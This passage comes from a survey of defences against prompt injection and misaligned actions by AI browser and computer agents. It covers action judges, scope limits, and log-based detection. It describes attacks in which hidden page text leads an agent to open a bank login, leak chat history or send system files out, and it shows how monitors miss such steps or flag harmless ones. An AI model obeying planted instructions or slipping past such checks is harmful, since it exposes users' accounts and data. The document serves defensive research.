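2. Action understanding works out what the action does. An agent's command may be no more than a click at a pair of coordinates, so the model has to find out which button is there.
3. Outcome prediction estimates what will happen if the action runs, including side effects.
4. Misalignment analysis combines these findings and decides whether the action fits the user's request.

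The judge also needs a record of what the agent has done so far. Screenshots of every earlier step would be slow and expensive to process, so after each action a model compares the screens from before and after and writes a short description of what changed. A description takes about 41 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), while a screenshot takes more than a thousand. In a test on 566 steps, the judge performed best with these descriptions, worse with screenshots and worst with a bare list of actions. The descriptions also cut the time per step from 18 seconds with screenshots to 11.

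When DeAction flags an action, it sends its analysis back to the agent, which proposes another action. This repeats until DeAction accepts a proposal or the agent runs out of attempts.

### The bank visit under DeAction

If DeAction had been monitoring the agent with the tram article, reading the article (line 2) would probably have passed the quick check, because summarising a page requires reading it. Opening the bank's login page (line 3) is not a normal step in summarising an article, so that action would have gone on to the full analysis.

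The injection analysis would examine the screen, which still shows the article. If a planted instruction is visible there, the judge can quote it. But text hidden from human readers, such as white letters on a white background, may not appear in a screenshot either, and then this part would report nothing. The next two parts do not depend on finding the instruction, and would establish that the agent is about to load a bank's login page and that this could lead to the user's financial data. The last part would compare this with "Summarise this article" and the written history, which records only that the agent has read a story about a tram line. Neither justifies a login, so DeAction should flag the action whether an attack or a mistake caused it.

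The agent would then receive the explanation and try again, probably by writing the summary. Lines 3 to 5 would never happen.

If the article had been the bank's notice about new fees, the history would include a page asking customers to sign in to read the full notice. The same login would go through the same stages, but the judge should then accept it, even though the request has not changed.

### Limiting what the judge reads

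Two other designs differ from DeAction mainly in the evidence they use. AlignmentCheck, part of an open-source security toolkit from Meta, reads the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that is planning a beach holiday and reads a travel site containing hidden instructions to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an attacker's server. When the agent starts to summarise the chat, AlignmentCheck should detect that the goal is no longer travel planning and stop the agent before it sends anything. Meta uses the toolkit in production, but the paper still calls AlignmentCheck experimental. AlignmentCheck also depends on the agent's written reasoning, which operators often cannot see and which may sound harmless.

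A judge that reads the same untrusted page as the agent can also be misled by it, so the usual defense is to isolate the judge from the page. Brave does this in its browser agent, an opt-in feature offered for early testing. Its alignment checker receives the system's instructions, the user's request and the agent model's response, but no raw website content. If the checker finds that an action does not match the request, the browser warns the user and asks for explicit permission. Brave acknowledges that a hostile page could still make the agent produce a response designed to fool the checker. Chrome's User Alignment Critic is also a separate model, which Google says is isolated from untrusted content.

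Isolation has a drawback in the example of the bank's fee notice. A checker that cannot read the notice has to rely on the agent's claim that the page requires a login. An agent that has obeyed a planted instruction might make the same claim.

### A benchmark of 2,264 steps

To measure how well judges work, Ning and colleagues built MisActBench, a set of 558 sessions in which people labelled 2,264 steps as aligned or misaligned. Of these steps, 1,264 are aligned and 1,000 are misaligned. Of the misaligned steps, 562 follow planted instructions, 210 cause unintended harm and 228 are merely irrelevant to the task.

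To collect sessions with attacks, Ning and colleagues ran several agents on four existing security benchmarks, including OS-Harm and RiosWorld, and kept only the sessions in which the attack succeeded. Mistakes without an attacker were too rare to collect this way, so they created sessions containing them. They took successful sessions on ordinary desktop tasks and had a language model choose a plausible error from 13 templates, such as deleting a file or changing its permissions. An agent then carried out the error as a separate task, and they spliced its actions into the original session and replayed the combined session to make sure it worked. The session in which an agent extracts a video's subtitles and then deletes the video was created this way.

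One annotator removed uninformative steps, such as waiting, and three others labelled the rest independently. Their labels had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when annotators always agree. A majority vote settled disagreements.

Ning and colleagues then tested DeAction, Task Shield and InferAct with four models as judges. The last column is not in their results, but follows from the precision, the recall and the number of steps of each kind:

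| Judge model | Method | Precision | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | DeAction | 89.9% | 76.8% | 7% |
| | Task Shield | 61.3% | 73.6% | 37% |
| | InferAct | 56.0% | 70.1% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeAction | 88.2% | 74.0% | 8% |
| | Task Shield | 59.5% | 75.8% | 41% |
| | InferAct | 48.4% | 96.0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | DeAction | 73.4% | 86.4% | 25% |
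| | Task Shield | 51.4% | 88.8% | 66% |
| | InferAct | 51.4% | 87.3% | 65% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | DeAction | 80.1% | 63.3% | 12% |
| | Task Shield | 50.6% | 69.0% | 53% |
| | InferAct | 47.1% | 89.0% | 79% |

Across the four models, the two earlier methods have a precision of about 47 to 61 percent. This is low, given that a program that flagged every step would have a precision of 44 percent, the share of steps in MisActBench that are misaligned. InferAct with Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes close to flagging every step, because it flags about four in five aligned steps.

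The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier methods. Fang and colleagues designed InferAct for a few critical actions, but here it had to judge every click, including many from which nobody could guess the task. Task Shield ran without its check on tool results. Ning and colleagues also had to adapt both methods to screenshots. Still, checking every step requires a method that works on ordinary clicks, and DeAction works far better on them.

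DeAction caught 90 percent of the steps that followed planted instructions, 74 percent of the harmful mistakes and 68 percent of the irrelevant steps. Ning and colleagues do not name the judge model used for these figures. They also had DeAction label the kind of mismatch it found. Its attack labels were right 96 percent of the time, but its harmful-mistake labels were right only 41 percent of the time. An investigator could therefore put some trust in DeAction's attack labels, but should treat the others as guesses.

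### Stopping actions in live sessions

Recorded sessions cannot show whether an agent recovers after a flag. Ning and colleagues therefore ran DeAction alongside three working agents, with GPT-5.1 Instant as the judge. They used 50 high-risk tasks with planted instructions from a benchmark called RedTeamCUA, and ordinary desktop tasks without attacks from OSWorld. Each cell gives the result without DeAction and then with it:

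| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed despite the attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 44% → 76% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% → 4% | 82% → 84% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 48% → 60% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this means 3 attacks in 50 succeeded instead of 30. Ning and colleagues tested Task Shield and InferAct only with OpenCUA-72B. With each, 22 percent of attacks still succeeded, and the success rate on ordinary tasks fell slightly. The small changes on ordinary tasks are weak evidence of harm or benefit, because the researchers took the figures for unprotected agents from a public leaderboard and did not rerun those tests.

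Across all three agents and both kinds of task, steps lasted 28.1 seconds on average, and the judge took 7.2 of those seconds. The quick check approved 45 percent of actions, in about 3 seconds each. Cost need not be a serious obstacle either. In tests on recorded steps, Ning and colleagues used a smaller model for the quick check and the summaries, which reduced the cost per step from about 1.1 cents to 0.4 cents with almost no loss of accuracy. Using a smaller model for the full analysis made detection clearly worse.

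DeAction flagged 16 percent of all steps in the live tests, and the agents corrected 78 percent of the flagged actions, usually at the first attempt. No human labelled these steps, so an action counted as corrected if DeAction accepted the revised version. The drop in successful attacks is better evidence, because the benchmark checks what happened on the computer.

### Later tests

The models in MisActBench's results all date from 2025. Two studies from summer 2026 tested judges on other material, and one of them used newer models.

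*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested how well judges could label 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with a plain prompt, chose the right label 79.9 percent of the time. DeAction with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 58 percent of the time and labelled only 21 percent of the unsafe actions as unsafe.

Most of the drop from DeAction's 84 percent accuracy on MisActBench comes from the extra label. The published precision and F1 figures imply that DeAction let through about 53 of the 244 actions it should have stopped. It stopped the other 78 percent or so, slightly more than its recall on MisActBench. It labelled most of the unsafe actions "unrelated", which would also have blocked them. The wrong label matters more to a security team that wants to deal with the most dangerous flags first.

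Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also found a kind of mismatch that judges handle badly. They took ordinary desktop tasks and changed only the computer's contents, so that doing the task carelessly would cause damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also holds other history that the agent should keep. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 17 of 45 such tasks unsafely. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview as a judge, the number fell only to 15. On single actions taken from these tasks, no judge chose the right label more than 57 percent of the time. Deleting browser history does serve the request, so the judge has to notice that the agent is deleting too much of it. It should be much easier for a judge to spot an agent logging in to a bank when the task is to write a summary.

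The other study, *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026), concerns honest mistakes by agents that call software tools, with no attacker involved. It compares a judge that uses a single prompt with ProvenanceGuard, which checks the evidence in stages. ProvenanceGuard first checks whether the tool suits the task, then whether values such as an amount of money can be traced to the request or to earlier results. Finally, it checks whether the context would justify a different action equally well. The model does not see the agent's proposed action during this last check, so it cannot simply find reasons for that action.

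Averaged over 11 models, the single-prompt judge missed 44.3 percent of the misaligned sessions on one benchmark and 32.4 percent on another. It also stopped 31.2 percent of the sessions in which the agent was succeeding at its task. ProvenanceGuard reduced these averages to 2.1, 18.7 and 13.0 percent, respectively. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newer models, it cut the share of successful sessions that were stopped from about 40 to about 5 percent. On the same benchmark, however, ProvenanceGuard with this model missed 19.5 percent of the misaligned sessions, compared with 13.1 percent for the single prompt, though this difference could be due to chance. Splitting the question into stages seems to help, as it did for DeAction, but it does not improve every result with every model.

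ProvenanceGuard can also miss unexpected visits, because it checks only tools that change something, such as those that send an email or transfer money. She and colleagues let tools that only retrieve information run unchecked to avoid interfering too much. In the running example, the agent could read the user's account page without the judge checking that action.

### Errors in DeAction's judgements

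Ning and colleagues looked at representative failures and found errors in the quick check and in all four parts of the full analysis. In two of their examples, a user who wants to download a dataset tells the agent to follow a document that an attacker has altered. In one, the download command also deletes a family photo, and the quick check approved the command because it matched the document. In the other, the document claims that the user must open ten terminal windows for the download to work, and the injection analysis treated this as part of the procedure. Such attacks are hard to catch by comparing actions with the request, because the user asked the agent to do what the document says.

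Other errors came from misreading the screen. DeAction flagged a harmless click on a "Slide" menu because it mistook it for a click on the "Window" menu. In another case, it approved a click that it predicted would change some formatting, but the click opened the print dialog.

The most troublesome error for people who have to deal with the flags is probably judging too narrowly what is relevant to a task. In Ning and colleagues' example, the user wants to copy a code repository to their computer, and the agent closes a file-manager window. DeAction correctly identified the action and predicted its result, but flagged it as unnecessary and counterproductive because the open window might have been useful later. The human annotators considered the action aligned, since the agent needed a terminal and was clearing the screen first. DeAction's instructions already tell the judge not to penalise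 normal steps in a workflow, so better wording may not be enough to prevent this error.

InferAct made a similar mistake in a simulated household. The agent correctly heated an apple and put it in the fridge, as its task required, but GPT-4 Turbo generated the objection that the apple might have needed slicing first.

Some of the narrowness is deliberate. DeAction's instructions treat any interaction with a random advertisement or pop-up, even an attempt to close it, as a departure from the task. This protects against fake close buttons, but a browser agent often has to close a newsletter pop-up before it can read an article. On OSWorld's ordinary tasks, which contain no planted instructions, DeAction still flagged 15.9 percent of steps. Some of those flags must have caught real mistakes by the agents, but these steps have no human labels, so nobody can say how many.

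## The third approach: fix the permitted sites and data in advance

The third approach fixes which sites an agent may visit before it reads any untrusted content. For the task "Summarise this article", the scope might be a single news site. If the agent then tries to open a bank's login page, the software can refuse the visit and record the refusal because the bank is outside the scope. The software doesn't have to work out whether the visit is unusual or whether it serves the request.

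Baselines and judges are right most of the time, but an attacker can keep rewording a planted instruction until one version gets past them. A check against a fixed list of permitted sites and data gives the same result however persuasive the page is, and even when there is no attacker and the agent has made a mistake.

In a paper highlighted by Willison (2025) in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere propose limiting agents so strictly that they cannot solve arbitrary tasks. They accept that this will make the agents less useful. People who favour limits still use detectors as a supplement. Google's Chrome, for example, has a classifier that checks every page its agent sees for planted instructions. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, concedes that the classifier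 cannot flag everything and presents it as an addition to limits on where the agent can go.

### How Chrome limits its agent

Parker, a member of Chrome's security team, described the design in December 2025. Google launched the agent as "auto browse" on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026).

The design builds on the browser's separation of websites by origin, which did nothing to stop Comet's agent from moving between the user's accounts. For each session, Chrome keeps two sets of origins:

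- **Read-only origins** are those whose content Chrome may pass to the model.
- **Read-writable origins** are those where the agent may also click and type.

Web pages often contain frames from other origins, such as advertisements. If a frame's origin is in neither set, Chrome leaves the frame out of what it sends to the model, so an instruction planted in the frame never reaches the agent. The agent can also send what it has read only to origins where it may write, which limits leaks.

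The agent's planning model can propose a new origin, but Chrome opens the page only if a gate approves the origin as relevant to the task. The gate receives no web content, so a hostile page cannot give it instructions directly. The gate also checks the new origin when a page sends the browser there by itself.

Web addresses need a separate check, because an agent can leak data just by opening one. For example, visiting attacker.example/482913 would send the one-time code 482913 to the site's owner. So when the model composes an address, Chrome applies a fixed rule that allows only known, public addresses.

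An agent can still take the wrong action on a permitted site. Chrome therefore uses an isolated judge, the User Alignment Critic, to check each action the planning model proposes and veto those that do not serve the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action. After a veto, the planning model receives feedback and can try again. If it keeps failing, it can return control to the user.

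The gate uses a variant of the critic to vet new origins. The browser enforces the result, but which origins Chrome permits still depends on a model's assessment of what the task needs.

Chrome checks for sensitive sites without using a model. Before the agent opens a site such as a bank or one with personal medical information, Chrome compares the address with a fixed list and asks the user to confirm. The user also has to confirm before the agent signs in through Google Password Manager, and the model never has direct access to the saved passwords. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" and ask.

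### The bank visit in Chrome

In the running example, Chrome's full design would treat the agent's steps roughly as follows:

1. The user has the tram article open and wants a summary, so news.example goes into the read-only set. The agent has no need to click or type there. Chrome hides frames from unrelated advertisers, but if someone planted an instruction in the article itself, the model will still read it.
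2. The agent proposes to open bank.example (line 3). The gate compares this with "Summarise this article" and should refuse. The agent returns to the summary, and the user probably notices nothing unless they read the work log, where Chrome shows each step.
3. If the gate approves the bank by mistake, Chrome finds it on the list of sensitive sites and asks the user to confirm. Someone who has just asked for a summary of a tram story has good reason to say no.
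4. If the user agrees out of habit, Chrome asks again before the agent signs in with the saved password (line 4).

The agent therefore reaches the account page in line 5 only if the models fail and the user approves twice.

If the article is the bank's own notice about fees, the user already has bank.example open, and its origin belongs in the scope. Chrome asks about the login, the user agrees, and the agent reads the notice. But an origin covers a whole site, so if the user's last ten payments are at the same origin as the notice, the origin sets will not keep the agent away from them, and only the critic might stop it.

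### What Google has switched on

Parker wrote that the first version Google shipped tracked only the read-writable set. With a single set, Chrome cannot mark a site as read-only for the agent.

The code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, gives some idea of what came next. In a copy from June 2026, checks on moves between origins and the prompt for sensitive sites are on by default, but the setting that requires confirmation of each new origin is off. According to comments in the code, when this setting is on, the browser can ask either a server or the user to approve the new origin. It can also run in a "dark launch" mode, which only logs the server's response. Before enforcing the check, engineers could use that mode to see how often it would interrupt people.

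Users may not get these defaults, because Google can change such settings through field trials. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) again described limiting the agent to relevant origins as a main part of Chrome's protection, but did not distinguish read-only from read-writable origins. It is therefore unclear whether the full design is running.

The difference matters little for the bank visit, because a bank should be on the sensitive list whether or not the gate is on. It could matter more for an attack like the one on Comet, which went through the user's Gmail. Parker's examples of sensitive sites are banks and medical sites. If the list doesn't include webmail and the gate is off, the critic has to flag reading email as unrelated to summarising a Reddit thread.

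### Deriving a scope from the request

Chrome's gate approves sites as they come up. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, instead had a language model write a complete policy for each task before the agent starts. Their program, Conseca, gives the model the request, a description of the available tools and some context the developer trusts, such as the user's name, email addresses and file names. The model does not receive the contents of emails or files, where an attacker could plant instructions. For each tool, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, with what inputs and why. A simple program then checks every action against the policy.

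In one example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting email. The rules are easy to audit, but requiring "urgent" in the subject line is too strict. If a colleague sends an urgent email with the subject "Server down", the agent cannot reply without changing the subject.

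Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 invented tasks with files and email, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, and averaged the results over five runs:

| Policy | Tasks completed out of 20 | Refused inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, forbids only deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column comes from a planted email that told the agent to forward messages about urgent security problems. Conseca blocked all forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This was one attack on a prototype, so it gives no general success rate. The agent completed two fewer tasks because Conseca blocked steps that were not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it, and the agent could not find another way to continue.

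A policy written at the start cannot cover actions that the agent learns about later. If the user says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", Conseca's model has to write the rules without seeing the email.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change during the task but controlled the direction of the change. Their main example is a request to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email:

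1. A language model writes a first policy from the request. It allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes to allow reading email, looking up the user's Slack details and posting to Slack. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes to allow messages only to that name. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies it automatically.
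4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for this and proposes to allow outgoing email, Progent recognises another widening, which the approver can refuse.

Progent does not rely on a language model to tell a narrowing from a widening. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that a policy P allows, including their inputs. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

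A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and any other change counts as a widening. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, checks this for all possible inputs. Between approvals, the set of permitted actions can therefore shrink or stay the same, but never grow.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On another benchmark, ASB, it reduced the share from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Shi and colleagues obtained these figures with an approver that accepted every widening of the policy, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and each widening, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. A policy written from the request alone and never updated still reduced the rate to 2.5 percent. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without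 it, but they show this only in charts, without exact figures.

Progent's score on AgentDojo is not much better than the 2.1 percent that Task Shield reached as a judge, though the two tests are not directly comparable because the rates without protection differ. Progent's guarantee is more distinctive, but it has limits. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that updates to Progent's policy may loosen it when a tool returns hostile text. The approval step prevents this only if the approver looks closely. Progent also does not stop attacks that stay within the permitted actions, such as persuading an agent to prefer one hotel over another. It works on tools with named inputs, so Shi and colleagues do not yet apply it to agents that click around a screen. A rule could restrict a page-opening tool to news.example, but it could not easily control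 a click at a pair of coordinates.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, goes further by separating the plan from the data. According to TechSpot, it uses two language models. A privileged model writes the plan as a short program, without access to the contents of emails or documents. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from. If untrusted data would affect a sensitive action, such as sending a message, the software can block the action or ask the user.

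For the tram article, the plan would be to fetch the page, have the quarantined model summarise it and show the user the result. A planted instruction could spoil the summary, but it could not add a visit to the bank, because the model that reads the instruction cannot open anything. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed the design after seeing "alarmingly little progress" on the problem in two and a half years.

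This approach requires a person or model to plan for pages they have not seen. Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the method to agents that operate a whole computer. In one version, plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. Many of the extra branches deal with what might be on the screen, such as a pop-up covering the page.

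### Blocked categories and written roles

A company can also set limits without looking at the request. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, a browser extension that lets the company's model operate websites, began as a pilot that blocked financial services outright. According to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*, category blocks, site permissions and confirmations together cut the success rate of attacks from 23.6 to 11.2 percent.

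Claude in Chrome now seems to ask for permission to access financial sites instead of blocking them by default. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes this permission step and states that adult and known pirated content remain blocked. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* still lists banking and other financial services among the default blocked categories, but the safety page appears to be more recent. In the running example, the old default would have stopped the agent at line 3, while under the new one the agent would ask the user for permission.

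Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also describes a scope for each task. In the extension's classic side panel, with manual approval switched on, Claude proposes a plan that names the websites it will use. Once the user approves the plan, Claude has to ask before it goes to any other site. The newer panel has no such plan. By default, Claude reviews each action for safety and asks only when it needs to, so for many users this review has replaced the list of sites. Companies can still set their own list, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* recommends starting with a restrictive one and expanding it over time.

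If an agent has one job, its operator can write down its scope as a role. In June 2026, Exabeam (2026) released Praxen, an open-source tool that compares such a description with the agent's code, its deployment settings or records of its behaviour, and reports where they differ. Praxen's *Make sure your agent does its job* calls the description a "Worker Remit". The remit sets out the agent's mission, the tools and channels it may use, whom it may deal with and what it must never do.

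Exabeam presents Praxen mainly as a check to run before deployment, ahead of the monitoring product it sells, according to SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam launches Praxen, an open-source tool to verify AI agent behavior* (2026). A remit could rule out personnel records for the agent that processes invoices before that agent had any history to form a baseline. It would help less with a personal browser agent, whose remit has to include the user's bank if the user also pays bills through the agent.

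### When the scope is too tight

A false alarm from a detector wastes an analyst's time, but the agent can often carry on. When a limit is wrong, the user's task fails or the user has to answer another prompt. In Conseca's tests, the policy that forbade all changes was perfectly safe but completed none of the 20 tasks. Parker writes that the balance between safety and friction is hard to get right before seeing how people's tasks interact with the limits, and that Google will tune the gate to reduce unnecessary friction.

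Prompts can also fail to protect users if there are too many. Tsai and Bagdasarian point to phone permissions, where people grant more than they should because they want to use the app. A user who has approved a news site's login page, its video host and its comment system may well approve the next request without reading it.

Supporters of limits can reply that the agent can ask for a wider scope when it needs one. In Progent, only 6 percent of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. This suggests that most changes need no human attention, though it doesn't measure how often a user would see a prompt during a task. Progent's attack rate was also low when the approver accepted everything, which is reassuring, but that result depends on the policy model rarely proposing to widen the scope dangerously.

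Letting the agent ask for access to more sites during a task brings back some of the judgement that a fixed scope was meant to avoid, particularly when a short request doesn't make clear which sites are needed. By the time it asks, the agent has read untrusted pages, and it may be asking because of an instruction planted in one of them. It therefore makes sense to keep firm limits on banks, medical records and similar sites even where the rest of the scope is flexible. A user whose agent pays bills every Friday would have to confirm one bank visit a week, but could also refuse if the agent asked to visit the bank after being told only to write a summary.

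## Whether the log holds enough evidence

If a user approves an agent's visit to the bank's website on Friday, an investigator who reads the log on Monday can confirm the approval only if the software recorded it. Scope rules depend on records of who approved which sites and actions, and when. Baselines can work with just site names and times, which many organisations already collect, while judges need the request and its context.

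Choosing a detector also means choosing what to record, because later analysis cannot faithfully recover what the log left out. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and concluded that a detailed log may not hold enough evidence, because what counts as enough depends on the question. Logging systems commonly record inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer record an agent's reasoning or permissions.

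### The bank visit in four kinds of log

The bank visit in the running example would look different in each of four common kinds of record:

| Record | What it would hold | What an analyst could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Network log | Connections to news.example and bank.example, with times and amounts of data | This computer contacted a bank |
| Browser log | Page addresses, perhaps with a label for pages the agent opened | The bank's login and account pages loaded |
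| Tool-call trace | Each tool the agent used, with its target and result | The agent signed in and read the account page |
| Full session record | All of this, plus the request, the article's text, any approvals and the agent's written reasoning | The user wanted a summary, and nothing in the article called for a login |

Most websites encrypt their traffic, so a network log usually has the site's name but not the page or its text. If the user had checked their balance while the agent was writing the summary, the entries could look the same as if the agent had visited the bank. A baseline built on this log would also mix the user's banking with the agent's activity, which would make a bank visit by the agent look ordinary.

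A browser log has more detail, but not every company has one. Google's *Chrome log events* describes how administrators can search records from managed browsers, including visits to unsafe sites. A real bank is not an unsafe site, so the visit would not stand out. Google says a company must manage the browser or the user's profile and turn on reporting to get these records, and that events about data protection require a paid product.

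The tool-call trace proves that the agent signed in, but it can't establish a mismatch without the user's request, because lines 3 to 5 would be identical if the user had asked for their balance. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) makes this argument more generally, using posts by agents on the platform Moltbook. For any post that an agent wrote on its own initiative, a private instruction that an outside analyst cannot see could have produced the same post. Timing occasionally helps, since a person needs a minimum time to write and send an instruction, but it doesn't help with most activity.

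An analyst can establish the mismatch only from the full session record. The request and the site names would be enough to raise suspicion, but the analyst needs the article's text to rule out the innocent possibility that it is the bank's own fee notice. Some products collect something close to a full record. Elastic, which makes log-search software, says its tool can collect data from ChatGPT's business version. This includes prompts, responses and tool calls for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and runs, memory use and calls to connected services for agents in a company's workspace.

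### What happens when nobody records approvals

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured what missing records cost a detector. They replayed recorded sessions from existing benchmarks through MonPoly, a program that checks logs against rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. One of their rules is

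□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

The box means "at every point in the log" and the diamond means "at some earlier point", so the rule says that whenever the agent destroys something, somebody must already have approved it. In one recorded session, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool to confirm the deletion and then deletes the entry. MonPoly does not flag the deletion, because the confirmation came first. In another session, the agent sends data out with no approval anywhere in the log, and MonPoly flags it. Rules can also set time limits. If consent to export data lasts 24 hours, an export 12 hours after the consent is allowed, but one after 48 hours is a violation.

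Kekatos and colleagues wrote five rules of this form, covering destroying data, switching off protections, spending money, sending data out, and changing settings or devices. The rules flagged 71.8 percent of the 483 attacks in STAC, a benchmark in which harmless-looking steps add up to harm, and 70.1 percent of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo. But they also flagged 36 of 123 benign AgentDojo sessions (29.3 percent), a rate Kekatos and colleagues consider too high for blocking actions automatically.

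The sessions contained almost none of the evidence that the rules need. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo sessions contained an explicit approval, and only 6 STAC sessions did. Neither benchmark recorded real times. When no approval is recorded, a rule that flags unapproved payments flags every payment, and Kekatos and colleagues concede that a list of keywords would have reached the same verdicts. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks but also 79.2 percent of benign sessions, because the tasks themselves include making payments.

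In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and the agent then works alone. The user never has a chance to approve anything, so better record-keeping alone would not have helped. Kekatos and colleagues compared this with τ-bench, a benchmark whose agents must get the user's confirmation before they change data. In 52.5 percent of τ-bench's 1,980 sessions, the user gave explicit permission before the change. Designers therefore have to build approval steps into an agent before its log can record any approvals.

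When the log contained useful context, the rules raised fewer false alarms. In two AgentDojo sessions, the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate session, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions, while in the attack, the recipient's number appears only in an email. A rule that flags only payments to unknown accounts cut false alarms from 11 to 6 in 25 benign sessions, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. Intruders can influence parts of a log, so such a rule should count an account as known only if a lookup made by the agent returned its number.

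None of the five rules covers reading, so they offer little protection against the bank visit. MonPoly might flag the visit by accident, because the keywords for changing settings and devices include "open_". If the agent used a tool called open_page, MonPoly would flag the bank's page along with every other page the agent opened.

Kekatos and colleagues ask the makers of benchmarks to record twelve fields for each event. They argue that this would be cheap, because the software has all twelve at hand when it calls a tool. The table explains the fields and fills them in for line 4 of the invented log, where the agent signs in to the bank:

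| Field | Meaning | Line 4 |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | When it happened | 09:14:12 |
| actor | Who acted | The agent |
| tool | The tool used | Browser control |
| action | What the actor did | Click |
| object | What the action affected | "Sign in" button |
| recipient | Who received data or money | bank.example |
| source | Where the data came from | Saved password |
| approval_id | Which approval covers the action | None |
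| session_id | Which session it belongs to | The summary session |
| state_before | The situation before | Signed out |
| state_after | The situation after | Signed in |
| trust_domain | Whether the source is trusted | Yes, the user's own browser |

A scope rule could flag the login because the approval field is empty. But none of the twelve fields contains the text of the request or of the pages, so a judge would also need both texts.

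### Connecting requests to system calls

Even a complete tool-call trace can miss what an agent did. When a coding agent runs a script it wrote, the trace contains a single entry for the run, whatever the script does. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a gap between an agent's intent and its actions on the computer. Monitoring inside the agent's software captures prompts and tool choices but loses track of other programs the agent starts. Monitoring the operating system captures every system call, which is a program's request to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. It doesn't capture the reasons for these calls, so an agent writing a script to analyse data looks the same as a hijacked agent writing malicious code.

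Their program, AgentSight, collects both kinds of evidence from outside the agent. It uses eBPF, a technology for running small, safety-checked programs inside the core of an operating system:

1. One set of probes copies the messages between the agent and its language model at the point where the computer encrypts or decrypts them. These messages contain the prompts and the model's responses.
2. Another set records system calls by the agent and by any program it starts.
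3. AgentSight joins the two records in three ways. It builds a family tree of programs, so that it can trace each one back to the agent. It looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response. It also looks for file names, web addresses or commands that appear in both a response and a system call.
4. A second language model reads the joined record, judges whether it looks like an attack and explains why.

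In one test, an agent had to download and build a software project. The project's instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent a system file listing the computer's user accounts to an outside server, as if this were part of the build. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. Zheng and colleagues report only this single demonstration and give no false-alarm rate.

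Zheng and colleagues also measured how much AgentSight slowed down Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks. The slowdown was 0.4 percent for compiling a project, 3.4 percent for exploring one and 4.9 percent for writing code. The average, 2.9 percent, is the basis for the paper's claim of less than 3 percent. Each figure comes from only three runs with AgentSight and three without, so the differences between tasks are rough. The second model does its analysis separately, and they do not report the additional resources it uses.

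The method suits coding agents better than browser agents. A click on a web page leaves little trace in system calls beyond a network connection, so the other half of the record, the messages to and from the model, would probably be more useful. These messages should contain the request, the page's text and the proposed click. To capture them, the operator has to control the computer the agent runs on, and often doesn't when a vendor hosts the agent.

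### Was it the agent or the user?

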